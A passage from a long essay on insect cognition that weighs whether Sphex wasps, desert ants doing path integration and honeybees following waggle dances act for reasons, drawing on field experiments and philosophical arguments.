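Going back inside may also be less foolish than it looks. Teschner noticed that some wasps enter the burrow head first, turn round inside and come out head first, ready to grab the prey and back into the burrow with it. These wasps go inside partly to turn round, so one that skipped the visit would have to find another way to turn. We don't know whether Fabre's wasps did this. Brockmann thought that her wasps repositioned their prey and went inside again because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

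The burrow may also be dangerous. According to the Encyclopedia of Life, females of Brockmann's species sometimes share a nest but fight if they meet inside while bringing in prey, so a wasp that carries in a grasshopper without looking first takes a risk. Parasites are another possible reason to look. Rosenheim (2021) suggests that a mother who discovers that a parasite has got into her nest should stop investing in that nest and start another.

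In nature, fetching back a cricket that has moved takes time, and something may enter the burrow while the wasp is away. If she always inspects the burrow after fetching her prey, she usually wastes a few seconds, but she may occasionally save her offspring. Since experimenters seldom move a wasp's prey, this could be a good rule, and following it could be biologically rational whether or not she has her own reason for looking.

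Some wasps can also change their method when the usual one fails. Teschner watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep sandy slope. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the entrance and turned round, but it slid away before she could grab it. The seventh time, she seized it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, held it back with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. This is only one observation, but it is hard to reconcile with a routine that allows no variation.

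### Why the simple version survived

Keijzer quotes many philosophers and cognitive scientists who took the story from Wooldridge without looking into the evidence. Even Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who knew about the Peckhams' results, used the story in 2007, with a footnote saying that the general idea was clear anyway. NC State University's *Case Study*, a teaching page on sand wasps, presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour and calls the wasp's behaviour "highly rigid".

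Keijzer suggests two explanations. One is that the story is useful to people who disagree about the mind. Fabre used it to show that insects have only instinct and nothing like a human mind, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human intelligence might also be a mechanism. Both sides wanted the wasp's behavior to be mechanical, so neither had much reason to check the story.

The other explanation is that people automatically sort what they see into agents and objects. Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson found in 2003 that a moving display which usually looked alive to people stopped looking alive when they could start it themselves. Similarly, a wasp may stop seeming like an agent once an experimenter can make her repeat her behavior at will. This is more speculative, because watching a display is different from reading about a wasp.

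### Remembering nine nests

The cricket trick tests only one small step in a wasp's nesting. Baerends also studied how his wasps fed their larvae. A mother looked after several nests at once and visited each without a caterpillar before bringing more food. Baerends replaced the natural burrows with plaster ones so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. He found that what the mother saw on this visit, including the size of the larva and the amount of food left, affected how much she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. So the same species that he could make repeat its routine at the entrance twenty times could also remember the state of several nests.

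*Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild* (Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster, 2025) reports a study of wild *Ammophila pubescens* on a heath in Surrey. A mother wasp puts one caterpillar and one egg in each burrow, covers the entrance and returns two to seven days later. If the larva is alive, she brings up to eight more caterpillars and seals the nest permanently. If it is dead, she lays another egg there and moves that nest to the end of her feeding order.

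The mothers remembered the locations of up to nine nests at once. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp* (Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.8 nests in a sample of 189 females. The nests were in bare sand, often among hundreds belonging to other females, yet only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. Without opening the nests to check, the mothers usually fed their young in order of age, which made it less likely that any would starve.

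The wasps did sometimes feed their young in the wrong order. This happened when a mother had more offspring to choose between or when a death had changed the order, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*. The researchers suggest that limited memory may sometimes be the cause, which seems plausible because both situations would give a mother more to keep track of.

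The researchers also swapped some of the first caterpillars for larger ones while the mothers were preparing their burrows. These mothers waited longer before bringing more food, and used the time to start other offspring. Field said in the University of Exeter's announcement that the wasps can remember what they fed their young. But according to the abstract, the wasps in this experiment decided by inspecting the nest again, not by remembering the caterpillar's size.

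Mothers also relied on memory when opening a nest would have exposed the larva to parasites, and inspected it again when the risk was lower. The wasp in the story, by contrast, checks her burrow whether or not she needs to.

Oi and colleagues offered caterpillars to wasps of the same species at different stages of nesting. Of 25 wasps about to inspect a nest, 22 refused the caterpillar, and some dropped it 10 centimetres away. Just after an inspection, often within a minute, 21 of 25 accepted one. The researchers conclude that a wasp's response depends on what she learns inside. However, they did not vary what was in the nests, so finishing the inspection might itself have made the wasps accept caterpillars. Baerends's experiments with plaster nests are better evidence that the contents matter.

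Not every wasp adjusts in this way. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* mentions another solitary wasp whose mothers seemed to give each offspring a fixed amount of food, without checking how much was already there.

### Innate, inflexible and without reasons

People usually tell the *Sphex* story as though three claims must be true or false together: that the wasp's routine is innate, that it is inflexible, and that she has no reasons for what she does.

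The routine is probably innate, at least in outline. A *Sphex* mother closes the burrow and leaves before her eggs hatch, so her daughters can't learn to nest by watching her. They might still improve with practice. The experiment of moving the cricket doesn't show whether they do, because rats and people can also get stuck in routines they have learned.

An innate routine can be flexible. Fabre thought the difference between his stubborn and clever wasps ran in families. If he was right, the clever wasps' ability to change was partly innate, although wasps from the same colony may also have behaved alike because they dug in the same soil. Mongabay concludes from the 2025 study that a mother is "not simply acting on instinct in a fixed sequence". Her sequence isn't fixed, but her tendency to feed the oldest larva first may still be instinctive.

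The routine is inflexible in some wasps at some steps, but nesting as a whole is not. A routine can have both fixed and flexible parts. *Induced parental care in a poison frog* describes how tadpoles on a frog's back set off a fixed series of actions: the frog travels to a pool, inspects it, leaves the tadpoles there and goes home. But to find the pool, the frog has to remember where it is.

Whether the wasp has reasons is much harder to establish. The philosopher Peter Carruthers took her repetition as a sign that she has no idea of the overall goal, but she might want the cricket in the burrow and know only one way of getting it there. Breaking out of the routine doesn't show that she has reasoned, either. A wasp that pulls the cricket in on the fifth round may have realised that another inspection is pointless, or her urge to inspect may have worn off, as people stop noticing a ticking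 clock.

The same goes for her memory. Field says a person would manage the nests by recalling what they had done, but nobody yet knows how wasps do it. A wasp might, for instance, go to the nest she remembers least strongly, which would often be the one she had left alone longest.

The best evidence that wasps respond to reasons is that they change how much food they bring depending on what they find in the nest. This looks like responding to reasons without reflection, but it isn't enough on its own, because a thermostat also adjusts to what it registers. A further test is whether a wasp still inspects her burrow when she has nothing to learn by doing so. Researchers could build a burrow whose bottom is visible from the entrance, and test wasps that don't need to go inside to turn round. If a wasp went in only when her view was blocked, that would be some evidence that she goes in to find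 something out.

### Human habits that repeat uselessly

People would also fail the *Sphex* test if one useless repetition were enough to fail it. A woman who knows that the power is off may still press the light switch out of habit every time she enters a dark room that evening, but nobody would conclude from this that she never acts for reasons.

If the woman differs from the wasp because she can recognise her mistake and stop, then counting repetitions is the wrong test, because it doesn't show whether either of them recognises a mistake. Ten of Brockmann's wasps did stop, whether or not they noticed anything, and some people keep checking a door they know is locked.

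A useless habit also tells us little about the rest of what someone does. The woman may have gone into the kitchen because she was hungry and knew there was bread there, even though she pressed a dead switch on the way in. Likewise, to find out whether a wasp has a reason for hunting crickets, we would have to study how she hunts, not only what she does at the entrance to her burrow.

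## Desert ants that compute the way home

*Cataglyphis* ants look for dead insects on open ground in the Sahara. A single trip can last more than an hour and cover over a kilometre, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. Yet an ant that finds food runs almost straight back to a small hole it cannot see, along a line it may never have walked before. Something in the ant must have combined the many short stretches of its outward path into one direction and one distance. Reasoning also means combining pieces of information to reach something new, so the ant's run home is a harder case than the digger wasp's repeated visits to her burrow.

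### A running total of movements

Biologists call this method path integration. According to Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, an ant gets its direction mainly from the sun and from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. This pattern shifts as the sun moves, and people can hardly see it. The Earth's magnetic field and the wind also help. The ant measures distance by its strides and, to a lesser extent, by how the ground seems to move past it. It combines these cues into a running total called the home vector, which gives the direction and distance of the nest.

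If each stretch of the path has a length d and a bearing b, measured clockwise from north, the ant's position relative to the nest is:

distance east = sum of d × sin b

distance north = sum of d × cos b

Suppose an ant walks 30 m east, then 40 m north, and finds a dead fly. The nest is now 30 m to the west and 40 m to the south. By Pythagoras, it is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m away, on a bearing of 180° + arctan(30/40), or about 217°. A real ant turns hundreds of times, but its displacements add up the same way, and it needs to remember only the total, not the path.

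Suppose an experimenter picks up the ant at the fly and carries it 20 m east. The ant took no steps, so its total stays the same. It will run 50 m on a bearing of 217°, stop 20 m east of the nest, and begin to search there. An ant following a scent or heading for something it could see would go to the nest itself.

Real ants make this mistake. In an experiment that Voegeli and colleagues recount, Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner carried ants from a feeding site to the nest entrance. Despite the nest's smell, the small landmarks around it and the nestmates running in and out, the ants hurried away in the direction that would have taken them home from the food. The total returned to zero only once an ant was inside the nest.

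Practice doesn't correct the mistake either. In another experiment, researchers repeatedly caught ants at a feeding site and released them at another spot nearby. Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned to run directly from the release site to the nest. They shifted their course home by some angle, but then shifted their next course to the food by the same angle. The ants apparently store one vector for each feeding site and reverse it for the return journey.

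### Ants on stilts and stumps

In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether ants measure distance by their strides. They trained ants to walk 10 m along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles and cut other ants' legs short. They then gave each ant a piece of food, put it in a second channel and recorded where it stopped running steadily and began searching back and forth for the nest. Later they tested the altered ants again, after the ants had walked out to the feeder on their new legs. There were 25 ants in each group, and these are the median distances they ran:

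| Legs | Altered at the feeder | Altered before the outward trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal, for comparison | 10.20 m | |

We should expect this if an ant takes about as many strides home as it took on the way out. Longer strides on the way home carry it too far and shorter ones not far enough, but the error disappears when its legs are the same length on both journeys.

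The ants' speeds are also evidence against the idea that they time their walks. Normal ants averaged 0.31 m per second, ants on stilts 0.29 and ants on stumps 0.14. At those speeds, the three groups would have run for about 33, 53 and 41 seconds respectively. If the ants had been timing themselves, all three groups should have run for the same length of time.

Stride length predicts the distance walked less accurately for ants on stilts than for ants on stumps. Ants on stilts took strides only 14% longer than normal, which should have carried them about 11.6 m, but they walked 15.3 m. The researchers could explain the extra distance by assuming that these ants walked home at 0.48 m per second, but the measured speed was much slower. The title of their follow-up paper, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes the mechanism as "a stride integrator that accounts for stride length and walking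 speed", so "step counter" is only a rough name for it.

### The error in the sum

The ants' calculation of the way home is also slightly wrong. In 1988, Martin Müller and Wehner made ants walk to food through L-shaped channels and found that they turned too far by a consistent angle when they set off home, so that their course would cross the first arm of the L.

Müller and Wehner suggested that the ants use a simpler calculation than the exact one. When an ant at distance r from the nest takes a small step s, at an angle δ to the line leading directly away from the nest, its distance grows by s × cos δ and its direction from the nest changes by (s × sin δ)/r radians. Their model replaces the cosine with straight lines and the sine with a polynomial, and includes a scaling factor that exaggerates the change of direction. With the value Müller and Wehner gave that factor, the ant that walked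 30 m east and 40 m north would set off for home about 13° too far to the left and cross its own eastward path about 12 m from the nest.

The ants also make this error outside channels. *Ant Navigation* describes ants that had to walk around a barrier on open ground to get home from a feeder. Once past the end of the barrier, they all veered to the right of the direct course, as the researchers had expected from the channel experiments.

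Vickerstaff and Cheung (2012), in *Which coordinate system for modelling path integration?*, point out that other models produce the same errors as Müller and Wehner's formula, so the errors don't show that the ant's brain contains the formula. In one of these models, the calculation is exact but the memory fades. If the 30 m east has faded to 22.5 m by the time the ant has walked 40 m north, the ant will head home on a bearing of about 209°, which is also too far to the left.

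Vickerstaff and Cheung show that this fading produces the same errors whether the ant stores its position as distances along fixed axes or as a distance and an angle, and whether it measures from the nest or from its own body. They conclude that it will be difficult or impossible to find out from behaviour alone how the ant computes its position, at least without also studying its random errors. But they see a problem with storing a distance and an angle. When the ant passes over the place where it expects the nest to be, as it does repeatedly while searching, the angle has to flip instantly by half a turn, whereas distances along fixed axes pass through zero.

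### A circuit that could do the adding

In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) proposed in detail how an insect's brain could keep the total, though they studied bees rather than ants. Their model is based on the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* explains that one group of cells in the model registers which way the bee is facing, relative to eight compass directions 45° apart. Another group adds up the bee's speed, weighted by how closely its heading matches each direction.

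In a simplified version of the computation for the ant's trip, each cell adds to its total the distance walked times the cosine of the angle between the walk and the cell's direction. A negative total means the cell's activity has fallen below its starting level.

| Cell's direction | After 30 m east | After a further 40 m north |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 40 |
| North-east | 21 | 49 |
| East | 30 | 30 |
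| South-east | 21 | −7 |
| South | 0 | −40 |
| South-west | −21 | −49 |
| West | −30 | −30 |
| North-west | −21 | 7 |

The numbers in each column follow a wave. After both walks, the wave is 50 units high and peaks at a bearing of 37°, the opposite of the 217° that leads home. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* explains that, in the bee model, the position of the wave gives the direction and its height gives the distance. No cell has to calculate a square root or an angle. To steer, the circuit compares the wave with the insect's current heading through connections shifted to one side or the other, and the insect turns towards the side with the better match.

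Stone and colleagues took the model's layout from bee brains and its compass and speed signals from recordings of cells, but they assumed the stored wave. Later work has supported parts of the model and complicated others. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* maps the wiring of the fruit fly's central complex and finds that it could, in principle, compute vectors of this kind. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes fly cells that seem to register the direction the fly wants to go, as the steering part of the model requires. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* suggests that flies also use a wave to store the direction in which they entered a plume of scent, but that they store it in the strengths of the connections between cells.

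In *Building a connectome of the insect brain's navigational center*, Gillet (2026) compares the compass circuits of bees, ants and flies. The circuits contain very similar cell types, although the fly's line separated from that of bees and ants more than 300 million years ago. But the feedback loops that keep the compass signal stable differ, so we can't assume that an ant's circuit matches a fly's or a bee's in every detail. Gillet also describes a cell type in a sweat bee that earlier accounts had missed and that may help with vector navigation.

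### What an ant has to learn

The method seems to be innate, since ants depend on it from their first walks outside. A young forager begins with short learning walks around the nest and repeatedly stops to look back toward the entrance. It can't see the entrance from the ground, so it has to use its home vector to know which way to face. It stores the views from these stops and learns from them what its surroundings look like when it is facing home. *Path Integration Provides a Scaffold for Landmark Learning in Desert Ants* (Müller and Wehner, 2010) describes this use of the home vector.

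The ant later learns views along its regular routes. If a familiar view and the home vector point in different directions, the ant may take a course between the two. Voegeli and colleagues think the ant gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at that place. In *The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks*, researchers positioned a long barrier so that it conflicted with the ant's compass. The result depended on whether they had caught the ant at the feeder, with its whole run home still ahead, or near the nest, when its home vector was close to zero.

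Ants also remember where they have found food. Voegeli and colleagues trained 60 ants to visit two feeders, A and B, in separate channels. The feeders were 4.1 m apart, and the channel walls hid everything except a strip of sky. The researchers then removed both feeders and opened a new channel that ran from A towards B. After failing to find food at A, 40 of the 60 ants went further towards B than away from it before making their first U-turn. Ants that knew only feeder A turned back about equally often on either side.

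A strip of sky gives ants a distorted compass reading. The researchers calculated that this distortion should have made the two feeders seem between 2.3 m and 5.7 m apart, depending on the time of day. The ants concentrated their searches closer to these mistaken positions than to the true one. This is good evidence that they were acting on a stored position, because the mistaken positions had nothing to attract them.

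### Representations of distance and direction

In *The Organization of Learning* (1990), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel used path integration as a central example in arguing against the view that animals learn only by forming associations. An ant coming home from a new place has never made that journey, so no reward can have strengthened its tendency to run 50 m on a bearing of 217°. Gallistel concluded that its brain must hold values for distance and direction and do something equivalent to arithmetic with them. He defined a representation as a brain process that corresponds to some feature of the world, where the animal uses that correspondence to fit its behaviour to the feature.

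The home vector clearly meets this definition. The doubts about the ant's formula barely weaken Gallistel's case, because every model that Vickerstaff and Cheung accept as complete path integration stores enough information to recover both distance and direction, though the format differs between models.

The philosopher Tyler Burge set a stricter condition in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He thinks scientists use "representation" too freely, for any inner state that varies usefully with something outside. Even a tree's rings vary with its age. Burge reserves the word for states whose accuracy or inaccuracy helps to explain what an animal does, and he finds the clearest cases in perceptual constancies. We see a plate as round from many angles, even though the image it casts in the eye is usually an oval. On this view, an ant's getting home doesn't by itself show that the ant represents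 where home is. If its return can be fully explained by an inner quantity that rises on the way out and falls on the way back, calling that quantity a "representation" adds nothing to the explanation.

Ants that walk over hills show something like a constancy. An ant that walks 10 m up a 45° slope covers only about 7 m of ground. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* reports that the path integrator stays accurate when part of the journey crosses a series of hills, so the ant must correct for slope. It responds to a distance in the world and not merely to the number of steps it takes. Someone who shares Burge's caution could reply that the slope is just one more quantity in the sum. But this reply is less attractive given the ants that searched for feeder B in the wrong place, because the simplest explanation is that they had the position wrong.

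### Whether the ant has inferred anything

Even if the ant computes with representations, it doesn't follow that the ant reasons. Human vision shows why. A person's eyes are about 6.5 cm apart, so her lines of sight meet at an angle of about 3.7° when she looks at a cup 1 m away, and about 1.9° when the cup is 2 m away. Her visual system uses this angle, along with small differences between the two images, to work out distances. She doesn't know the angles and couldn't state the rule. In a 3D cinema, she sees a ball fly out of the screen even though she knows the screen is flat.

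Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German scientist, called such processes unconscious inferences. The name is partly justified, because they go from evidence to a likely conclusion. But the woman sees that the cup is 1 m away without inferring it, because her visual system computed the distance at the sub-personal level. If we call the ant's path integration reasoning just because it combines information correctly, we have to say the same of her eyesight and of a pocket calculator.

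The ant at its nest entrance looks rather like the woman in the cinema. It runs off even though everything around it indicates that it has arrived. Here the ant doesn't bring one piece of information to bear on another, as a reasoner usually can.

However, the comparison with vision is also compatible with the ant having reasons. Although the woman didn't infer the distance of the cup, she can use it in deciding to reach out. In the same way, a home vector that the ant didn't work out itself might still give it a reason to run south-west. An ant can use the same stored vector to go out for food and, reversed, to come home. That looks a little like a belief about a place that can serve two different desires, and less like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, in which the fact and the instruction are inseparable. This is weak evidence, though, because a simple switch that reverses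 the vector when the ant picks up food would have the same effect.

People can find their way back in two ways, which illustrate the difference between computing and inferring. *Dissociable cognitive mechanisms underlying human path integration* reports an experiment in which volunteers walked two sides of a triangle and then tried to return to the start. Some were told to keep track of the starting point as they walked. Others were told to remember the shape of the path and work out the way back at the end, and this second group was more accurate overall. Working out the way back from a remembered shape is reasoning by almost anyone's standard, but keeping track while walking needn't be. Researchers generally assume that other animals keep track, and this is enough to explain the ants' runs home.

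An ant's shortcut between two feeders could be explained in two ways. If food A lies 30 m east of the nest and food B lies 40 m north, the ant could subtract one remembered position from the other and conclude that B is 30 m west and 40 m north of A. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that bumblebees can keep several such vectors in long-term memory, which would make this sort of calculation possible. Voegeli and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, in which the ant's running total is still active at A, so the ant only has to recall the vector for B and walk until the total matches it. Going home is the same task with a target of zero. *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants* (Collett, Collett and Wehner) describes such a comparison as essentially vector subtraction, so both explanations involve computing a difference.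 But on the simpler one, the shortcut gives us no more reason to speak of inference than the ordinary run home does.

How ants handle their own uncertainty is a better place to look for reasons. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* reports that ants search a wider area after longer trips, when their estimate of the nest's position is likely to contain more error. In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, homing ants ignored carbon dioxide drifting from a nest while their home vector still put them far from home. That makes sense, because a nest in the wrong place probably belongs to a hostile colony. The ants that ran from their own nest entrance also look less foolish, because in nature an ant that is 50 m from home by its own reckoning is almost never already there.

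These ants may be responding to evidence without reflecting on it, or they may be following two fixed rules: search more widely after a long trip, and ignore nest smells until the vector has nearly run out. Comparing trips of equal length could help distinguish these explanations. If ants searched more widely after walking under a narrow strip of sky than after walking the same distance in the open, they would be responding to how good their information was, not just how far they had gone.

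## Honeybee dances and what their followers do with them

A desert ant works out its way home from its own movements. A honeybee can also learn the direction and distance to flowers she has never visited by following a nestmate's dance. For a long time biologists treated the dance as a purely innate signal, but even an innate signal can give its receiver information to reason with. A bee that follows a dance might simply fly the course it indicates, or she might combine the message with what she already knows about the countryside, as a reasoner would.

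### How a dance gives direction and distance

A forager that has found good food dances on the vertical comb inside the dark hive, with other bees crowding around her. She runs straight forward while waggling her abdomen, circles back to where she began and repeats the run, usually switching the side on which she circles back. The angle between this waggle run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive. If she runs straight up, for example, the food lies in the direction of the sun. The longer each run lasts, the further away the food is.

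Suppose the sun is on a bearing of 150°, and the dancer's runs point 45° to the left of vertical and last half a second. The food is then on a bearing of 150° − 45° = 105°. If each second of waggling stands for 800 m, the food is 400 m away. That rate is only illustrative, since the real one differs between landscapes, as *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* points out.

A follower also has to allow for the movement of the sun, whose bearing can change by more than 40° in an hour. If it has moved to 190° by the time she leaves, and she still flies 45° to the left of it, she will end up about 270 m from the food. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* that bees learn how the sun moves through the day and use this to convert the danced angle into a compass bearing. So bees need some learned knowledge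 just to read a dance, although the conversion may be no more of a personal inference than the ant's path integration.

Bees judge distance by how much scenery passes them, Scientific American reports. After flying 6 m through a narrow tunnel with patterned walls, a bee dances as though she had flown several hundred metres, and her followers look for the food much too far away. In 2000 Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues calculated from tunnel experiments that each millisecond of waggling stands for 17.7° of image movement. *The miscalibration of the honeybee odometer* (Luebbert and Pachter, 2024) disputes this calculation, which relies on 186 m of outdoor flight producing 350 milliseconds of waggling. A reply, *Miscalibration of simulations* (2024), objects that one of Luebbert and Pachter's simulations gave the bees' average waggle times as much spread as single waggles, though averages vary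 less. The dispute affects the exact rate, but the evidence that followers use the dance comes from other experiments.

### Following the followers

The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch, who decoded the dance, concluded that it guides other bees to the food. Some biologists, among them Adrian Wenner, thought that those bees found the food by smell instead. One reason for doubt was that the bees took much longer to arrive than a direct flight should.

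Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, settled most of this argument by tracking recruits with radar. The recruits flew straight in roughly the danced direction and then searched, which explained the delay. The researchers also carried some recruits up to 250 m from the hive before releasing them. According to *Bees equipped with radar solve waggle dance controversy* (2005), these bees flew in the direction that would have taken them from the hive to the food, so they missed it. A desert ant makes the same mistake when an experimenter carries it sideways.

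Smell still plays a part. Followers touch the dancer with their antennae and take drops of nectar from her. When researchers caught followers and exposed them to that nectar's scent, the bees stuck out their tongues in response. In *The cognitive side of communication in social insects*, Giurfa (2025) concludes that recruits leave the hive knowing roughly where the food is and expecting it to have a particular smell.

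### Bees that had nobody to follow

Young bees normally follow dances for several days before they dance themselves. In *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether they need to. The researchers set up five colonies in which all the workers were one day old, so that the first bees to forage had never met a dancer. Five control colonies, from the same sources, had bees of all ages. Bees in both kinds of colony first danced at about nine or ten days old, after visiting a feeder 150 m away. The researchers filmed five bees from each colony, then filmed them again 20 days later.

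The bees with nobody to follow did dance, but their waggle runs varied more in direction, they more often circled back on the same side twice in a row, and they overstated the distance. Twenty days later, their directions were more consistent and their dances more orderly, but they still overstated the distance. The control bees made none of these errors in their first dances.

Dong and colleagues conclude that bees need social learning to dance correctly. They are probably right about distance, but this is less clear for the other errors. The bees might have improved on those because they were older, had practised flying and dancing, or had followed other dancers. The only dancers they could follow had started out as badly as they had, so they must have improved without experts to copy. The experimental colonies also had no older bees, so the young ones missed more than the chance to follow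 their dances.

Ken Tan, one of the researchers, suggests in a Chinese Academy of Sciences announcement (2023) that experienced dancers may pass on a distance code suited to the local scenery. A bee flying through a wood sees more movement per metre than one crossing a meadow, so a single inborn code would not suit every colony. This is a plausible reason for bees to learn the code, but the experiment did not test it.

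The dance is therefore innate in some respects but not in others. Bees that have never encountered a dance still produce waggle runs that indicate a direction and a distance, so the basic pattern is innate in the same sense as a hand-raised jay's burying, but its accuracy is not wholly innate. Lehrman's complaint that the word "innate" discourages research looks fair here, because von Frisch's work was more than half a century old before anyone deprived bees of dances in this way.

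Less is known about how bees come to understand dances. Asian honeybees can use the dances of European honeybees, whose waggle runs are shorter, but *East Learns from West* does not establish whether they learn to do so.

Dances also vary with the audience. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*, found that dancers were less precise when suitable followers were scarce, even when the dance floor was crowded with bees too young to follow. The researchers suggest that a dancer who feels few bees touching her wanders more widely between runs in search of followers, which makes the runs less precise. This explanation is simpler than supposing that dancers take less trouble when nobody is paying attention.

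### Dances that pointed to a lake

The biologist James Gould thought that followers judge whether a message makes sense. He trained foragers to visit sugar water on a boat in the middle of a lake. *Bee learning and communication* recounts his report that their nestmates would not go there, although bees from the hive often crossed the lake to collect pollen. Dewey's psychology textbook adds that bees did respond to dances that indicated the opposite shore. If Gould was right, a follower could work out that the dance indicated a place in the lake, recall that flowers don't grow on water and stay at home, which would be a good example of reasoning.

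However, nobody watched the followers inside the hive, so Gould's result could mean either that they rejected the dances or that they set out and turned back at the water. Wray, Klein and colleagues (2008, *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations*) repeated the experiment and found no evidence that followers refused to respond to dances for the lake.

The later result removes the best-known evidence that bees check messages for plausibility, but it doesn't show that they have no mental map. A bee might know that there is a lake in the direction the dance indicates and still follow the dance. Not checking may even be sensible, since a dancer has normally just come back from the food.

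Bees also sometimes disregard a dance because they remember another feeding place. In experiments Giurfa describes, experienced foragers returned to the place they remembered instead of going to the location the dance indicated. They relied more on dances when the remembered place stopped providing food. This flexibility is useful, and it might involve comparing two sources of information. But it might involve only a habit of visiting one place, which weakens when the visits go unrewarded and leaves the bee more ready to respond to a dance.

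### Maps and sums of vectors

In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way with a "cognitive map", an inner representation of how places are arranged. Scientists have since attributed cognitive maps to animals from chimpanzees to honeybees (Dhein 2023). An animal with such a map can set a course between any two places on it, even if it has never taken that route.

Randolf Menzel, a German neurobiologist, and his colleagues found that bees sometimes take shortcuts between a feeder they know and one they know only from a dance. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that how likely they are to do this changes with the distance and angle between the two feeders. But Menzel conceded in *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019) that the bees might just be adding the vector from the dance to one they had flown themselves.

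The 2023 experiment by Wang, Chen, Menzel and others was a more demanding test. Dancers advertised a feeder 384 m from the hive on a bearing of 60°. The researchers caught recruits as they left the hive, fitted them with radar transponders and released them at the hive or at one of five other sites. None of the recruits had found food at the feeder before, and it had no scent or markings to attract them.

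The feeder was 333 m east and 192 m north of the hive. If the researchers released a recruit 700 m due east of the hive and she treated the dance only as an instruction, she would fly 333 m east and 192 m north and end up 700 m from the food. If she knew where both she and the food were on a map, she could instead fly 367 m west and 192 m north to the food.

Recruits usually began by flying in roughly the danced direction, and then searched. At some point, more than half the bees from every release site in familiar country made a strong run towards the real food. Of the bees that started at the hive, 82% did so. Some recruits came closer to the real food than to the place where the danced course should have taken them. This was true of 17% and 28% of the bees from the two release sites west of the food, and of 45%, 69% and 94% from the three sites to the east. Among bees from a distant hive,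 which didn't know the area, none made a strong run towards the food from one site, but 38% did from another.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues classified each run by whether it headed for the food, the false location indicated by the danced course or the release site, but did not include the hive as a possible destination. A bee released east of the food that drifted towards home would usually get closer to the food and further from the false location, whether or not she was looking for the food. The bees from the distant hive don't rule this out, because they did not know which way home was. Recruits released to the west had to fly away from the hive to reach the food, so a tendency to fly home can't explain their runs, but the danced direction already took them roughly the right way.

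Even if the recruits were heading for the food, they might have done so without a map. In the imaginary case, suppose the recruit recognises a tree near the release site and remembers that home is 700 m west of it. If she adds the danced vector, 333 m east and 192 m north, she gets 367 m west and 192 m north, the same course a map would have given her. She only needs to remember the way home from certain landmarks and be able to add vectors. Wang and colleagues argue that existing models of this kind would not take recruits to the food, because they combine vectors leading to the hive or to food the bee has already visited. But a model could also include the danced vector.

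On either explanation, the recruit combines what she learned from a dancer with what she remembers about the landscape, so the choice between them matters less to the question of reasoning than it might seem. She would not need to combine the two to fly the danced course from the wrong starting point.

In *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) tested whether recruits expect to see what the dancer saw. The dancers had flown north from the hive along a gravel road. The researchers released recruits at the hive, beside a similar road, or at the edge of open grassland 185 m from the roadside site. All 21 recruits released at the hive first flew a straight stretch in the direction the dance indicated, compared with 19 of 24 beside the road and 12 of 21 at the grassland. The recruits beside the road then searched along it and a neighbouring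 road, while those at the grassland mostly stayed near where they had started. A dance gives only direction and distance, so any expectation of a road must have come from the recruit's own memory.

But bees might follow roads regardless of what the dancer saw. To rule this out, the researchers reanalysed older data instead of running new controls. Bees from a distant hive had not followed the roads, but those bees were lost. In the 2023 experiment, where the dancers had flown over grass, recruits released at one roadside site had not followed the road either. But recruits released at another, which the researchers used again in 2025, had searched partly along the road, which also led to their food. The experiment is therefore suggestive, but it does not settle what the recruits expected.

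In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) looked for a simpler ability. They trained dancers to a feeder in a patterned tunnel, caught recruits leaving the hive and made them fly through a different tunnel 2 m long. Some recruits had to start up to 30° to one side of the direction of the food. When these recruits came out, they turned back towards where the food should have been. They left the camera's view in less than a second on average, so they had little time to look for landmarks.

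The researchers suggest that the bees combined the direction and distance given by the dance with path integration, a running record of their own movements. After a 30° detour, a bee heading for the food itself should have turned back by about 35°, while one that resumed the danced direction should have turned by 30°. The recruits' courses varied too much to reveal a 5° difference, and some were off by more than 90°. Experienced foragers that flew several different detours each seemed to aim for one particular place, which hints that bees can correct for a detour. If recruits can do the same, they combine another bee's message with this record, without using a map.

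### Free recombination

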